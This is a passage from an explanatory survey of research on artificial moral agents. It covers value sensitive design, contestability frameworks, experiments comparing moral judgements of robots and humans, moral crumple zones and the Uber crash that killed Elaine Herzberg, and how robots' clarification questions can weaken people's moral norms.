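A year before these interviews appeared, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber presented *Computers Are Social Actors* at the same conference. In one of their experiments, people were polite to a computer that had tutored them, rating it more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one. Friedman and Millett cited this work as part of a growing body of evidence that even people who understand computers sometimes respond to them socially.

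Some designers saw this as an opportunity to build systems that drew users into a social relationship. Friedman and Millett thought their results should make such designers cautious. A lonely man who treats a robot as a companion may also blame it for things that are its manufacturer's fault.

These findings let HCI researchers study moral machines without first settling what a moral agent is. A patient who feels that his robot has betrayed him will stop telling it when he is in pain, even if Himma is right that only a conscious being can deserve blame. Designers have to plan for that reaction whether or not they think it is mistaken.

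Robots are physically present, and they often work around several people. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, observe that much research in human-robot interaction, a field related to HCI, has looked at one person doing a task with one robot. They want researchers to study a wider range of ethical situations, including groups of people, groups of robots, and the ways people react to a robot's physical presence. For example, an experiment with one volunteer and one robot would not reveal the problem that arises in a shared room at a care home, where a robot that reminds one resident about her incontinence medicine also tells her neighbour that she takes it.

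### Value sensitive design

Friedman went on to develop value sensitive design with several colleagues. In this approach, designers treat values such as privacy and autonomy as things to design for from the beginning, as they would treat speed or cost. The work has three parts, which designers usually repeat as the product takes shape:

- In conceptual work, they ask who will use the product, who else it will affect, and which of these people's values are at stake.
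- In empirical work, they use interviews, surveys and observation to find out what the people concerned actually think and do.
- In technical work, they examine how particular features of the product support or obstruct those values.

A camera in an elderly woman's bathroom could detect a fall. In the conceptual work, researchers identify her daughter, her paid carers and her visitors as people the camera affects, although only the woman lives with it. In interviews, she might say she would welcome an alarm but does not want anyone to see her undressed. Engineers could then replace the camera with a sensor that detects a body on the floor and records no image.

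This solution requires no moral agent. The engineers have settled the conflict between safety and privacy in advance, so the sensor is an implicit ethical agent. That suits van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who want machines to be safe and people to make the moral decisions. The same interviews would also help someone building a moral agent. The Andersons' medication robot needs a figure for how much risk justifies interrupting a patient, and patients may have views about it that neither a doctor nor an ethicist would guess.

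The Moral Machine also collected people's preferences, but it asked millions of visitors about imaginary crashes. A value sensitive designer talks at length to a few dozen people about a product that will affect them, and can ask why they want what they want. Neither method determines whose preference should prevail when people disagree. If the woman wants no alarm at all and her daughter insists on one, the interviews will reveal the conflict but won't resolve it.

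### Beyond Kant and Bentham

Designers also bring their own moral theories to the work. John Zoshak and Kristin Dew published a paper on this subject at CHI in 2021, *Beyond Kant and Bentham: How Ethical Theories Are Being Used in Artificial Moral Agents*. The title refers to Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist, and Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism.

Citing Zoshak and Dew, Gorichanaz argues in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022) that deontology and consequentialism are still the theories HCI researchers understand and apply most widely, that both fall short as moral guides to present technology, and that virtue ethics is a promising alternative. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) reports that the same two theories also dominate in artificial moral agents, perhaps because rules and outcomes are easy to compute.

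That explanation should worry designers, since ease of programming is no evidence that a theory is correct. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) makes the related complaint that existing designs tend to be tied implicitly to one ethical theory or family of theories, even though no theory is widely accepted. Someone who buys a care robot therefore also gets a moral standpoint, probably without being told what it is.

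The ethical theory a designer chooses affects what information the machine can record as well as how it decides. A robot that scores each action for harm, benefit and autonomy cannot record that a man gladly takes his tablets from his neighbour but refuses them from a machine. A designer who started from kindness or friendship would be more likely to ask about the neighbour, and the robot might then do best by reminding the neighbour to bring the tablets.

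Gorichanaz wants HCI to take up virtue ethics because technology now changes people's lives too fast for ethical theories based on rules or consequences. Nobody can list in advance all the rules a new product will need or foresee all its consequences. Even Kant's test, whether we would want everyone to act in the same way, requires knowledge of the future. Gorichanaz gives the example of asking in 2005 whether it would be good for everyone to be on Facebook. The virtues are more flexible because they include practical wisdom, the ability to act well in a particular situation.

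HCI researchers had paid little attention to virtue ethics. When Gorichanaz searched the proceedings of the field's main conferences for that phrase in July 2021, he found 17 papers. A wider search turned up nothing older than 2001, and most of the results dated from 2019 or later. Human-robot interaction was one of the four main topics, and some of those papers were about whether robots could be competent moral actors.

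Gorichanaz's argument from unpredictability is not enough to favor virtue ethics over consequentialism. Even a wise and honest designer in 2005 could not have foreseen Facebook's effects. She might have responded better once they appeared, but so might a consequentialist who kept measuring outcomes and changed the product when the results were bad. Virtue ethics can more plausibly explain why a designer would keep checking for those effects.

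It is also unclear what a programmer should do with virtue ethics. Van Berkel and colleagues wondered how anyone could quantify "a courageous algorithm". Gorichanaz replies that they have misunderstood the idea, because virtue ethicists would design products that help people practise courage rather than try to make an algorithm courageous. Some machine ethicists do hope to give robots virtues. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, which simulates the forgetful care-home resident, is an example of this work. HCI researchers and machine ethicists can therefore both recommend virtue ethics but disagree about whether people or robots should become virtuous.

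### Machines that argue with their users

Most designers of moral agents want the machine to make good decisions. *Moral Agents for Sustainable Transitions* (Laschke, Bucher and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for a workshop at CHI in Hamburg, suggested that the machine could also argue with people about their own decisions. Laschke, Bucher and colleagues were interested in how to get people to live in ways that damage the environment less.

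HCI researchers had mostly approached this aim with tools that make some choices easier or harder, or with displays that provide information. Laschke and colleagues imagine three devices for someone who is about to drive a short distance:

- A key holder makes it more effort to take the car than the bicycle.
- A smartwatch shows how much extra carbon dioxide the car trip will produce.
- The car itself, or an AI spokesperson for the pedestrians who will breathe its exhaust, tells her that driving on such a nice day is wrong and debates the matter with her.

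The key holder gets in the woman's way even if she has sprained her ankle, and it gives no reason. The talking car would state its values, and she could answer back. Laschke and colleagues see this as an improvement on both older approaches to values in design. Designers used to impose their own values bluntly, and value sensitive designers then tried to represent the values of the people concerned. A moral agent would take a position of its own and leave it open to discussion.

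They also propose agents that speak for those who cannot attend a meeting, such as future generations, other species or an ecosystem. If a town council were discussing a new road through a marsh, an agent could argue on the marsh's behalf.

How open the discussion would be depends on what the user can change. Laschke and colleagues write that designers must include sustainable aims in their systems because of the climate crisis, and that this will put the systems in opposition to some users. The woman can then argue about today's trip but not about the aim. Unless some fact about her life, such as her sprained ankle, can change the car's response, she is being lectured rather than taking part in a real discussion.

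Agents that represent the absent raise a different difficulty, because those they represent cannot correct them. An agent that speaks for a river might oppose a hydroelectric dam, while one that speaks for future generations might support the dam because it replaces a coal plant. Designers or training data would supply both positions. Human campaigners also speak for rivers without being asked, but an audience usually knows that a campaigner has an opinion. The same audience might mistake the agent's position for the river's interest.

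The workshop plan shows how HCI researchers can study a machine before anyone has built it. The workshop would have up to 25 people in Hamburg and 30 more online. Groups of four or five would imagine a better future and then act out an everyday encounter with a moral agent, with one person playing the machine. Each group would perform good and bad versions of the same idea, then interview the players about how the encounter felt.

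A role-play of this kind requires almost no resources, and it might quickly show that people find an argumentative car unbearable. It would be weaker evidence that they would like one, because a person playing a car can tell when a joke has gone wrong or when to stop talking, and a real system might not. The participants would also be volunteers willing to spend a day on the subject. Laschke and colleagues set out a plan and a research agenda, which includes finding out when and why people attribute moral agency to a system. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a machine's moral arguments change what people do.

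### Contesting a machine's decisions

People harmed by a self-driving car need contestability, which means that those affected by a system can challenge its decisions and have them changed. Being able to argue with the car is of little use to them after the fact. An explanation alone does not provide contestability, since a company can explain a decision fully and still refuse to reconsider it. An off switch doesn't provide it either, because the decision may already have caused harm.

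According to a 2023 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), an applicant rejected by a computer may be unable to get an explanation that anyone can understand. Even with an explanation, the applicant gains nothing by blaming the computer and may not know which person to petition. By contrast, when a human official makes a biased decision or forgets to ask an important question, people can challenge the official's reasoning and hold the official responsible.

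Researchers had already proposed ways to make AI systems in general contestable. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, argues that machines which claim to make moral decisions need a framework of their own, because people must be able to challenge them on moral grounds. Her "5E framework" sets out five grounds for a challenge:

| Ground | What a challenger can object to |
|---|---|
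| Ethical | Bad consequences, a violated right or duty, or a breach of an ethical principle |
| Epistemological | False, missing or irrelevant information, or biased data |
| Explainable | The lack of an adequate explanation |
| Empirical | A bad or unintended result, even though the machine had the right information |
| Evaluative | The lack of any way for people to give feedback, intervene or override |

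Aijaz gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a moral module, an add-on like the one that spares ladybirds. The robot mistakes a pet turtle for a pest and hurts it. The owners can object on ethical grounds, because the robot harmed an animal and upset the household, and on epistemological grounds, because it misidentified the turtle. If the robot cannot explain what happened, they can object to that too, because they cannot tell whether the cause was a technical glitch or a programmed response.

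The other two grounds would apply if the accident had gone differently. Suppose the robot recognised the turtle, tried to steer it gently out of the way, and pushed it down the stairs. The robot had the right information and a good intention, so the objection would be empirical. If the owner saw this coming and could not stop the robot, she would also have an evaluative objection.

The distinctions are useful because different faults need different repairs. If the robot cannot recognise turtles, it needs better perception, and a stronger rule against harming animals would not help. Waymo's school bus recall involved two of the grounds. The software wrongly predicted that the car was blocking the bus, which is an epistemological fault, and it ranked clearing the way above waiting, which is arguably an ethical one. Waymo corrected the ranking. A parent who complained only that the cars were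 "unsafe" would not have distinguished the two faults.

A challenger is also supposed to say at what stage of the machine's development the problem arises, and how far its effects reach. Aijaz distinguishes effects on an individual, on the people around that individual, on society and on the whole world. She combines the three elements in a formula:

P ∩ E ∩ S ⇒ C

Here *P* stands for the phase of production, *E* for the grounds, *S* for the sphere of influence and *C* for the resulting challenge. The symbol ∩ normally means the overlap between two sets, but a phase of production and a moral objection have no members in common, so the formula is best read as a reminder to state *P*, *E* and *S*. Aijaz also lets challengers score each element to show how urgent the case is. They choose the scores by their own judgement, so the turtle's owner and the manufacturer could produce very different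 charts for the same accident.

Some of Aijaz's definitions need work. She ties deontological objections to violations of accepted AI standards and guidelines, which would leave out a machine that wronged someone while complying with all of them. She also counts a machine as lacking virtue if it violates an ethical principle. Gorichanaz would call this a familiar confusion, since virtue ethics is not about following rules. Finally, Aijaz writes as if all artificial moral agents were neural networks whose decisions even experts can hardly decipher. That is true of a robot run by a large language model, but anyone can read the rule in the Andersons' medication robot.

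Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important, because a human decision should take precedence over the machine's. But in many hard cases, the humans disagree. When a man refuses his tablets and his nurse wants the robot to insist, the principle doesn't determine which of them may override the robot. Allowing every owner to override every moral constraint would also allow the burglar in *Robot & Frank* to do so.

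Aijaz developed the framework by posing questions about contestability and answering them using ethical theory and discussions with experts. She reports no trial of it. None of the examples comes from a real complaint, and no one outside the research has used the checklist to make one. Researchers could test the checklist by giving relatives of care-home residents a record of a robot's day with several mistakes planted in it. Half would use the checklist, and half would write a complaint in their own words. Researchers could then compare how many mistakes each group found and whether engineers could tell from the complaints what to repair.

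Aijaz acknowledges some practical limits on people's ability to challenge these machines. People usually contest a product only after its release, when it may already have made millions of decisions. Complaints tend to get attention once a problem affects a community, so one injured person may wait a long time. In medicine and war there may be no time to object, and the law on how to challenge such machines is unclear.

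The people with the most reason to contest a self-driving car's behavior may not be its users. A taxi passenger can report a bad ride through an app, but a cyclist frightened by the same car has no account, no record of the trip and possibly no idea which company to write to. Designers could help the cyclist without making the car reason about ethics, by putting a number and a web address on its side and keeping the sensor data long enough for the cyclist to use it.

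### Hold the designers to account instead

Some researchers conclude that HCI should concentrate on the people behind the machine and not pursue moral machines. Friedman and Millett had already given similar advice, since they wanted systems to show users that a human is responsible. Gorichanaz's hope of helping people become better is also no reason to automate their moral decisions.

One position in computer ethics gives this view a theoretical basis. It holds that when somebody acts with the help of a computer, the user, the machine and the designer whose intentions shaped the machine all contribute to the action. All three deserve moral scrutiny, so a computer is never morally neutral. But it is not a moral agent by itself, because what it contributes comes from the people who made it and use it. On this account, a medication robot that nags its patient is carrying out a decision made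 by its programmers and the doctor who entered the settings, and the patient should complain to them.

Supporters add that talk of moral machines can make it harder to find the people responsible for them. If a company invites customers to debate right and wrong with its car, they will be arguing with a machine that cannot change company policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that some writers have responded to increasingly autonomous computers by reconsidering what a moral agent is, and others by rethinking what responsibility requires of people. The dissenters want HCI to work on responsibility.

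Supporters of moral machines can answer that accountability usually begins after something has gone wrong. A designer who accepts full responsibility for a care robot still has to decide what it does when a patient refuses his tablets and the nurse is busy. Laschke and colleagues point out that every designed system influences what people do and contains values, whether or not anyone has stated them, so a robot without moral reasoning still contains values. For example, a sensor that calls a patient's daughter after twenty minutes without movement puts safety above undisturbed sleep, even though it has no representation of either.

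The reply shows that designers cannot avoid moral choices, which the dissenters already believe, but it doesn't show that the machine should make any of them. Its supporters still need cases where the machine's judgement on the spot would be better than a rule written beforehand, and where the people affected could still find out who was responsible for that judgement.

Much of the practical work is the same on either view. Whether a machine weighs duties or follows a fixed timer, designers have to find out what the people around it value, tell them who chose the settings, and give them a way to object. With the care robot, however, one side would improve the robot's ability to judge whether a refusal is serious, while the other would make sure the patient could see the doctor's instructions and ask her to change them.

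## Do people judge a machine's moral choices as they judge a person's?

The designer of an artificial moral agent could start from what a good nurse or driver would do, but the public will accept the result only if people hold machines to the same standards as humans. Since 2015, psychologists have tested whether they do by describing the same choice to different groups, telling some that a human made it and others that a robot did. The results depend heavily on what participants are asked, because people may agree that a robot and a human should do the same thing, blame them differently for doing it, and still object to the robot making the decision.

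### The runaway mine train

Bertram Malle and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, presented at a human-robot interaction conference in 2015. In their version of the trolley problem, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail switches in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes and steering. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The repairman or robot can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner working there.

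Malle's team asked participants for three kinds of judgement. Permissibility is about whether the agent may do something it has not yet done. Wrongness is about the act, once participants know what the agent chose. Blame is about the agent, so it also depends on the agent's reasons and circumstances. For example, a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug has done something wrong, but she deserves little blame if the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle.

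Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner. They also blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone. According to two later papers, participants did not blame the robot less for doing nothing, but the papers differ on whether they blamed it more. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports equal blame for both choices, while *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports more blame for doing nothing.

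Malle and Scheutz tested whether this depended on what people think a robot looks like. They showed participants a drawing of a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot, a human or a stationary computer. The text about the two robots was identical. Participants rated blame on a slider from no blame to the most possible. The table gives average ratings from two of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for doing nothing |
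|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with a picture | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People judged the humanoid robot in the same pattern as they judged a human. In the first experiment, they gave it about 10 points more blame for diverting the train than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save many, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

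The evidence for this is thin. The difference did not appear in the second experiment, the largest of the three with 941 participants, where people blamed every agent more for acting. In the first experiment, a direct comparison of the two robots gave *p* = 0.11, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Researchers usually require less than one in twenty (*p* < 0.05). For the text-only comparison in the third experiment, Malle and Scheutz report *p* = 0.031, but that figure fits only a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. The difference between human and robot also disappeared in the first experiment when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner".

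Depending on the experiment, 23% to 36% of participants also refused to treat an artificial agent as something one can blame. Fewer, 12% to 17%, refused to judge whether its act was wrong. Someone can call an act wrong and still think that only the programmers deserve blame for it.

Malle and colleagues returned to the dilemma in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), which covers thirteen studies. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that these studies found people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such cases. The main difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. One explanation is that people sympathize with a human who can't bring themselves to kill a colleague, but may make no such allowance for a machine. The later studies suggest that people apply much the same rule to both, although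 the original finding seemed to show that they want robots to follow a different one.

### Saving the innocent or saving the most

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) concludes more broadly, from more than 80 experiments, that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. That would explain why people might want robots to be utilitarian.

The mine train dilemma is a poor test of this idea because the option that saves the most lives is also the only one that requires the agent to act. People who criticise a robot for letting four miners die may want it to maximise lives saved, or they may think a robot that does nothing in an emergency is useless.

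Sundvall and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations with a story in which every option is an action. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water and drift apart. A lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two motorboaters, so saving more people means saving those who caused the accident. The lifeguard is a human in one version and a robot in another.

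The project consisted of seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a public web survey, reported as the eighth experiment. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale of moral approval. They rated the robot one point higher when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two drunk boaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. So people preferred the robot to make the less utilitarian choice, and they cared less about which choice the human made.

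The survey ran on the website of the Finnish public broadcaster Yle and received about 19,000 answers. Its questions were only about a robot, and it added a version in which a motor failure caused the crash and nobody was at fault. The table shows how acceptable people found each rescue, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

| Cause of the crash | Robot saves one fisherman | Robot saves two motorboaters |
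|---|---|---|
| The motorboaters were drunk | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| A motor failed | 4.93 | 5.10 |

Fault made a difference of more than three points, and the extra life less than 0.2. The second figure may understate how much people care about the number of lives saved, because everyone saw the drunk version first and some may have carried their sympathy for the fisherman into the next question. In a later controlled experiment, when all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, people did prefer the lifeguard to save two.

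These results qualify the claim that people want robots to be utilitarian. Sundvall and colleagues argue that people expect robots to follow whichever norm stands out in the situation, and judge them more harshly than humans for breaking it. That norm is to save the most lives in the mine case and to put the innocent first in the lake case.

The evidence that people judge humans and robots differently is weaker than the evidence about innocence. In the first three experiments, the difference in how people judged the two kinds of lifeguard had *p*-values of about 0.04, just under the conventional limit. The difference did not recur in the fourth, which had only one motorboater, so saving the innocent no longer meant saving fewer people. The robot's appearance and intelligence had no simple effect. People did not apply the harsher judgement to a flying drone that merely followed its program,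 but they did apply it to a humanoid robot that did the same.

Other studies also suggest that the standard depends on the job. Sundvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged robot nurses more harshly than human nurses for forcing medicine on a patient, but judged them as favourably as human nurses, or more so, for refusing. In another experiment, people blamed a human pilot more for disobeying an order to launch a missile that might kill bystanders than for obeying it, but blamed an AI equally for both. Chen and Xie cite a study on allocating scarce resources in which people wanted an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare more often than they wanted a human to. These results give designers of care robots no reason to assume that the public wants machines to maximise welfare.

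### Who programmed the robot?

Most of these stories don't mention where the robot came from. Chen and Xie tested whether reminding people that somebody programmed it affects their moral judgments. In August 2025 they gave the mine train dilemma to 1,002 US adults, using quotas to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether it was permissible to divert the train towards the single miner, and whether the agent should do it.

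| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot alike, as in Malle's thirteen studies. Support for the sacrifice was 8 to 13 percentage points lower when the story mentioned the engineers than when it left out the robot's origins. The robot's act and the number of deaths were the same in all three robot versions.

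Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that such people see the sacrifice as the best available outcome but also as a violation of a rule against killing. A machine that can only label options "allowed" or "forbidden" cannot represent that view.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the effect of mentioning engineers. One is that a program turns a tragic exception into a policy, because the engineers decide calmly, months earlier, for every mine where the robot will work, while the repairman decides once, under pressure, about five people he can see. The other is that people object to giving a machine such a task at all, whatever the engineers tell it to do. Some participants' written reasons support the second explanation. Of those who read about the programmed robot, 12.4% objected mainly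 that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% when the story left out the engineers. But a language model sorted these answers into categories, and Chen and Xie call this analysis tentative.

The experiment can't rule out a third possibility, that participants distrusted the engineers' employer rather than the act of programming. The story mentions "the company's engineers", and a company has an interest in what its robot does. A version with engineers from a public rescue service would help to separate the two explanations.

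#### Whose standard should the designer meet?

The results give a designer three standards to choose from: how people think a human should act, how they think a machine should act, and how they think a human should program a machine to act. Chen and Xie call this choice the "alignment target problem", after the effort to align AI systems with human values. Researchers who ask the public what a robot should do usually measure the second standard. In this study, 79% supported the robot diverting the train, but only 65% thought engineers should program it to do so. A company that relied on the first figure could discover only after an accident that fewer people supported its engineers' decision.

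One argument for the third standard is that a judgement is better informed when it takes into account that somebody programs the robot or chooses the examples it learns from. The standard also concerns the decision that designers actually face, since they are never at the switch themselves.

The opposing argument is that the miners themselves have reason to want engineers who program the robot to divert the train. Suppose five miners know that four of them will be on the train and one on the side rail, but not who will be where. Each has a one-in-five chance of dying if the robot diverts the train and a four-in-five chance if it doesn't. If people become stricter merely because they now have a human to hold responsible, their strictness may protect the engineers' consciences while putting the miners at greater risk. A deontologist would answer that the engineers must not plan to kill an innocent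 man, whatever the odds beforehand. The survey cannot settle this dispute, but designers can learn from it that more people will side with the deontologist once they consider the engineers' role.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The programmed robot differed from the unexplained one on permissibility (*p* = 0.029), but the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points. The difference between the engineers and the unexplained robot just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.053), and the difference between the engineers and the repairman fell right on it (*p* = 0.050). None of the permissibility differences remains significant after correction for the six possible comparisons between the four versions.

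The answers about what should be done provide stronger evidence, but mainly because the unexplained robot scored so high. The engineers' scores differed clearly from that robot's (*p* = 0.001), but not from the repairman's (*p* = 0.058). So it is fairly well established that mentioning engineers changes how people judge a robot, but much less well established that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a person on the spot.

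The figures for the repairman and the robot were both 71.1%, but with about 250 people in each group, the study could have missed a true difference of up to 8 points. The wording of the question may also have hidden a small difference. As Chen and Xie describe it, the question used almost the same words that made the difference in blame disappear in the 2016 experiment.

The most important limitation is that Chen and Xie told one story to people in one country. They did not say whether the engineers had written a rule for the robot or trained it on examples, and people might be more forgiving of training, which nobody fully controls. Even in the strictest version, more than 60% of people approved of the sacrifice.

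### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

Approving of what a robot does is different from wanting it to decide. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) examined whether people want machines to decide, in nine studies with nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. Participants rated whether it was appropriate for a human or a machine to make a decision, whether that agent should make it, and whether it should be forbidden from doing so. The table shows the combined ratings on a scale from 1 (least acceptable) to 5.

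| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life and death while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Releasing prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The aversion persisted even when the outcome was good. When the surgery succeeded, people still rated the machine that chose it lower than the doctor who made the same choice. In a further study of the missile strike, success raised the ratings of the human officer and the machine by similar amounts, so a large gap remained.

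Bigman and Gray explain the aversion partly by the kind of mind people think a machine has. Participants credited machines with some ability to think and plan but almost no ability to feel, and those who saw less of a mind in the machine were less willing to let it decide. This resembles Himma's view that only a conscious being can be a moral agent. Some of the stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could have caused some of the aversion. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the missile study without that phrase, the gap was almost as large.

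Although perceived mind correlates with acceptance of a machine's moral decisions, making a machine seem to have more of a mind may not increase that acceptance. Bigman and Gray tested this by having a medical computer speak either in a flat voice or in an expressive one that claimed to have emotions. People saw the expressive computer as somewhat more capable of feeling but were no more willing to let it decide about surgery, possibly because they found it eerie.

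Limiting the computer to advice and raising its success rate both worked better. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor after hearing the computer's advice. In another study, only 7% of people chose a computer over a doctor when the two had equal success rates. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer and 28% still chose the doctor.

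The better computer lost its advantage when people did not see it side by side with the doctor. Participants who rated only one decision-maker rated the computer (95% success rate) 2.63 and the doctor (75% success rate) 2.94, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Patients usually meet one decision-maker at a time, so a hospital that published its computer's success rate without its doctors' might persuade few of them.

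Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) also found that consumers object to algorithms making morally relevant trade-offs, but they gave a different reason: people expect algorithms to consider only consequences. If so, people might object less to a machine that visibly took rights or fault into account, even if nobody thought it could feel. The robot that saved the innocent fisherman is an encouraging example, but Sundvall's team asked whether its decision was right and did not ask whether a robot should have been making it.

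The difference between those questions also explains why Bigman and Gray's results do not contradict Chen and Xie's. A participant can believe that a robot at the switch should save the four miners and also that the mine should have put a person there. Sundvall and colleagues use the nurse and missile studies to argue that people do not always judge machines' decisions as worse. This is compatible with a general reluctance to let machines decide.

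It is less clear how far the aversion extends. Bigman and Gray included no everyday decisions for comparison, so their results may reflect a dislike of machines making any important decision, moral or not. They also ran the studies in or before 2018, when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car. Waymo's passengers now let software make life-and-death driving decisions tens of thousands of times a day, though they may do so for convenience, without having changed their moral views.

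### The moral crumple zone

In the laboratory, participants know exactly what the robot did and often have nobody else to blame, but in real accidents there is usually a person nearby. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

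Elish's examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. Automation had left them with little practice at this, and they had to take over when it was hardest. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on those. Elish argues that people assign responsibility to operators in such cases as if they had more control than the system gave them, though she doesn't claim that the operators are always innocent.

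Experiments on cars suggest that ordinary people do assign blame in this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This seems to reverse Malle's finding that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing, but the robot in the mine acts alone, whereas the car has a human at the wheel who could have stepped in.

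### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, contrary to LaCroix's description. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians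 outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed emergency braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

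Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly, and failing to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

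Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. But in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had one task that mattered and was not doing it, so she deserved much of the blame she received. But her employer had her watch the road alone for hours while a machine drove, and did not do enough to keep her alert. It had also removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone and the braking system that might have made up for her inattention. Elish's idea applies best to the criminal case, in which one employee was held responsible for a failure that the board had traced to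 several organisations.

Moral reasoning by the car could not have saved Herzberg, because the software never established that there was a person in front of it. There was also no responsibility gap in the strict sense, since investigators could name several people and organisations at fault. Robotaxis now operate without a safety driver, who was the most obvious person to blame. In a case like the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, the public might instead blame the remote assistant as the person closest to the event.

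## How does a machine that voices moral judgements affect its users?

An artificial moral agent that talks can change what people consider acceptable. Suppose a man keeps refusing his heart tablets, and his daughter tells the care robot to crush one into his yoghurt. If the robot asks which yoghurt to use, she will probably conclude that it is willing to do so, and perhaps that hiding medicine in someone's food is acceptable. If it refuses, she learns that at least the robot's designers object. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tested how people react to both kinds of reply, and to robots that protest against an order or give moral advice.

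### Asking for clarification

Robots that take spoken orders often ask for clarification as soon as their software detects that a phrase could refer to more than one thing. They usually do this before any moral reasoning, so a robot may ask how to carry out an act that its rules forbid.

The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation explains why such a question can mislead. People assume that others ask only for information they need. A robot that would refuse either way does not need to know which yoghurt the daughter means, so its question implies that at least one answer would be acceptable.

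Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with 58 Americans recruited online. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory where a computer had been running an experiment all night. They then rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible Pepper would think it was. Half of them then watched a second video in which a person told Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone then answered the two questions again.

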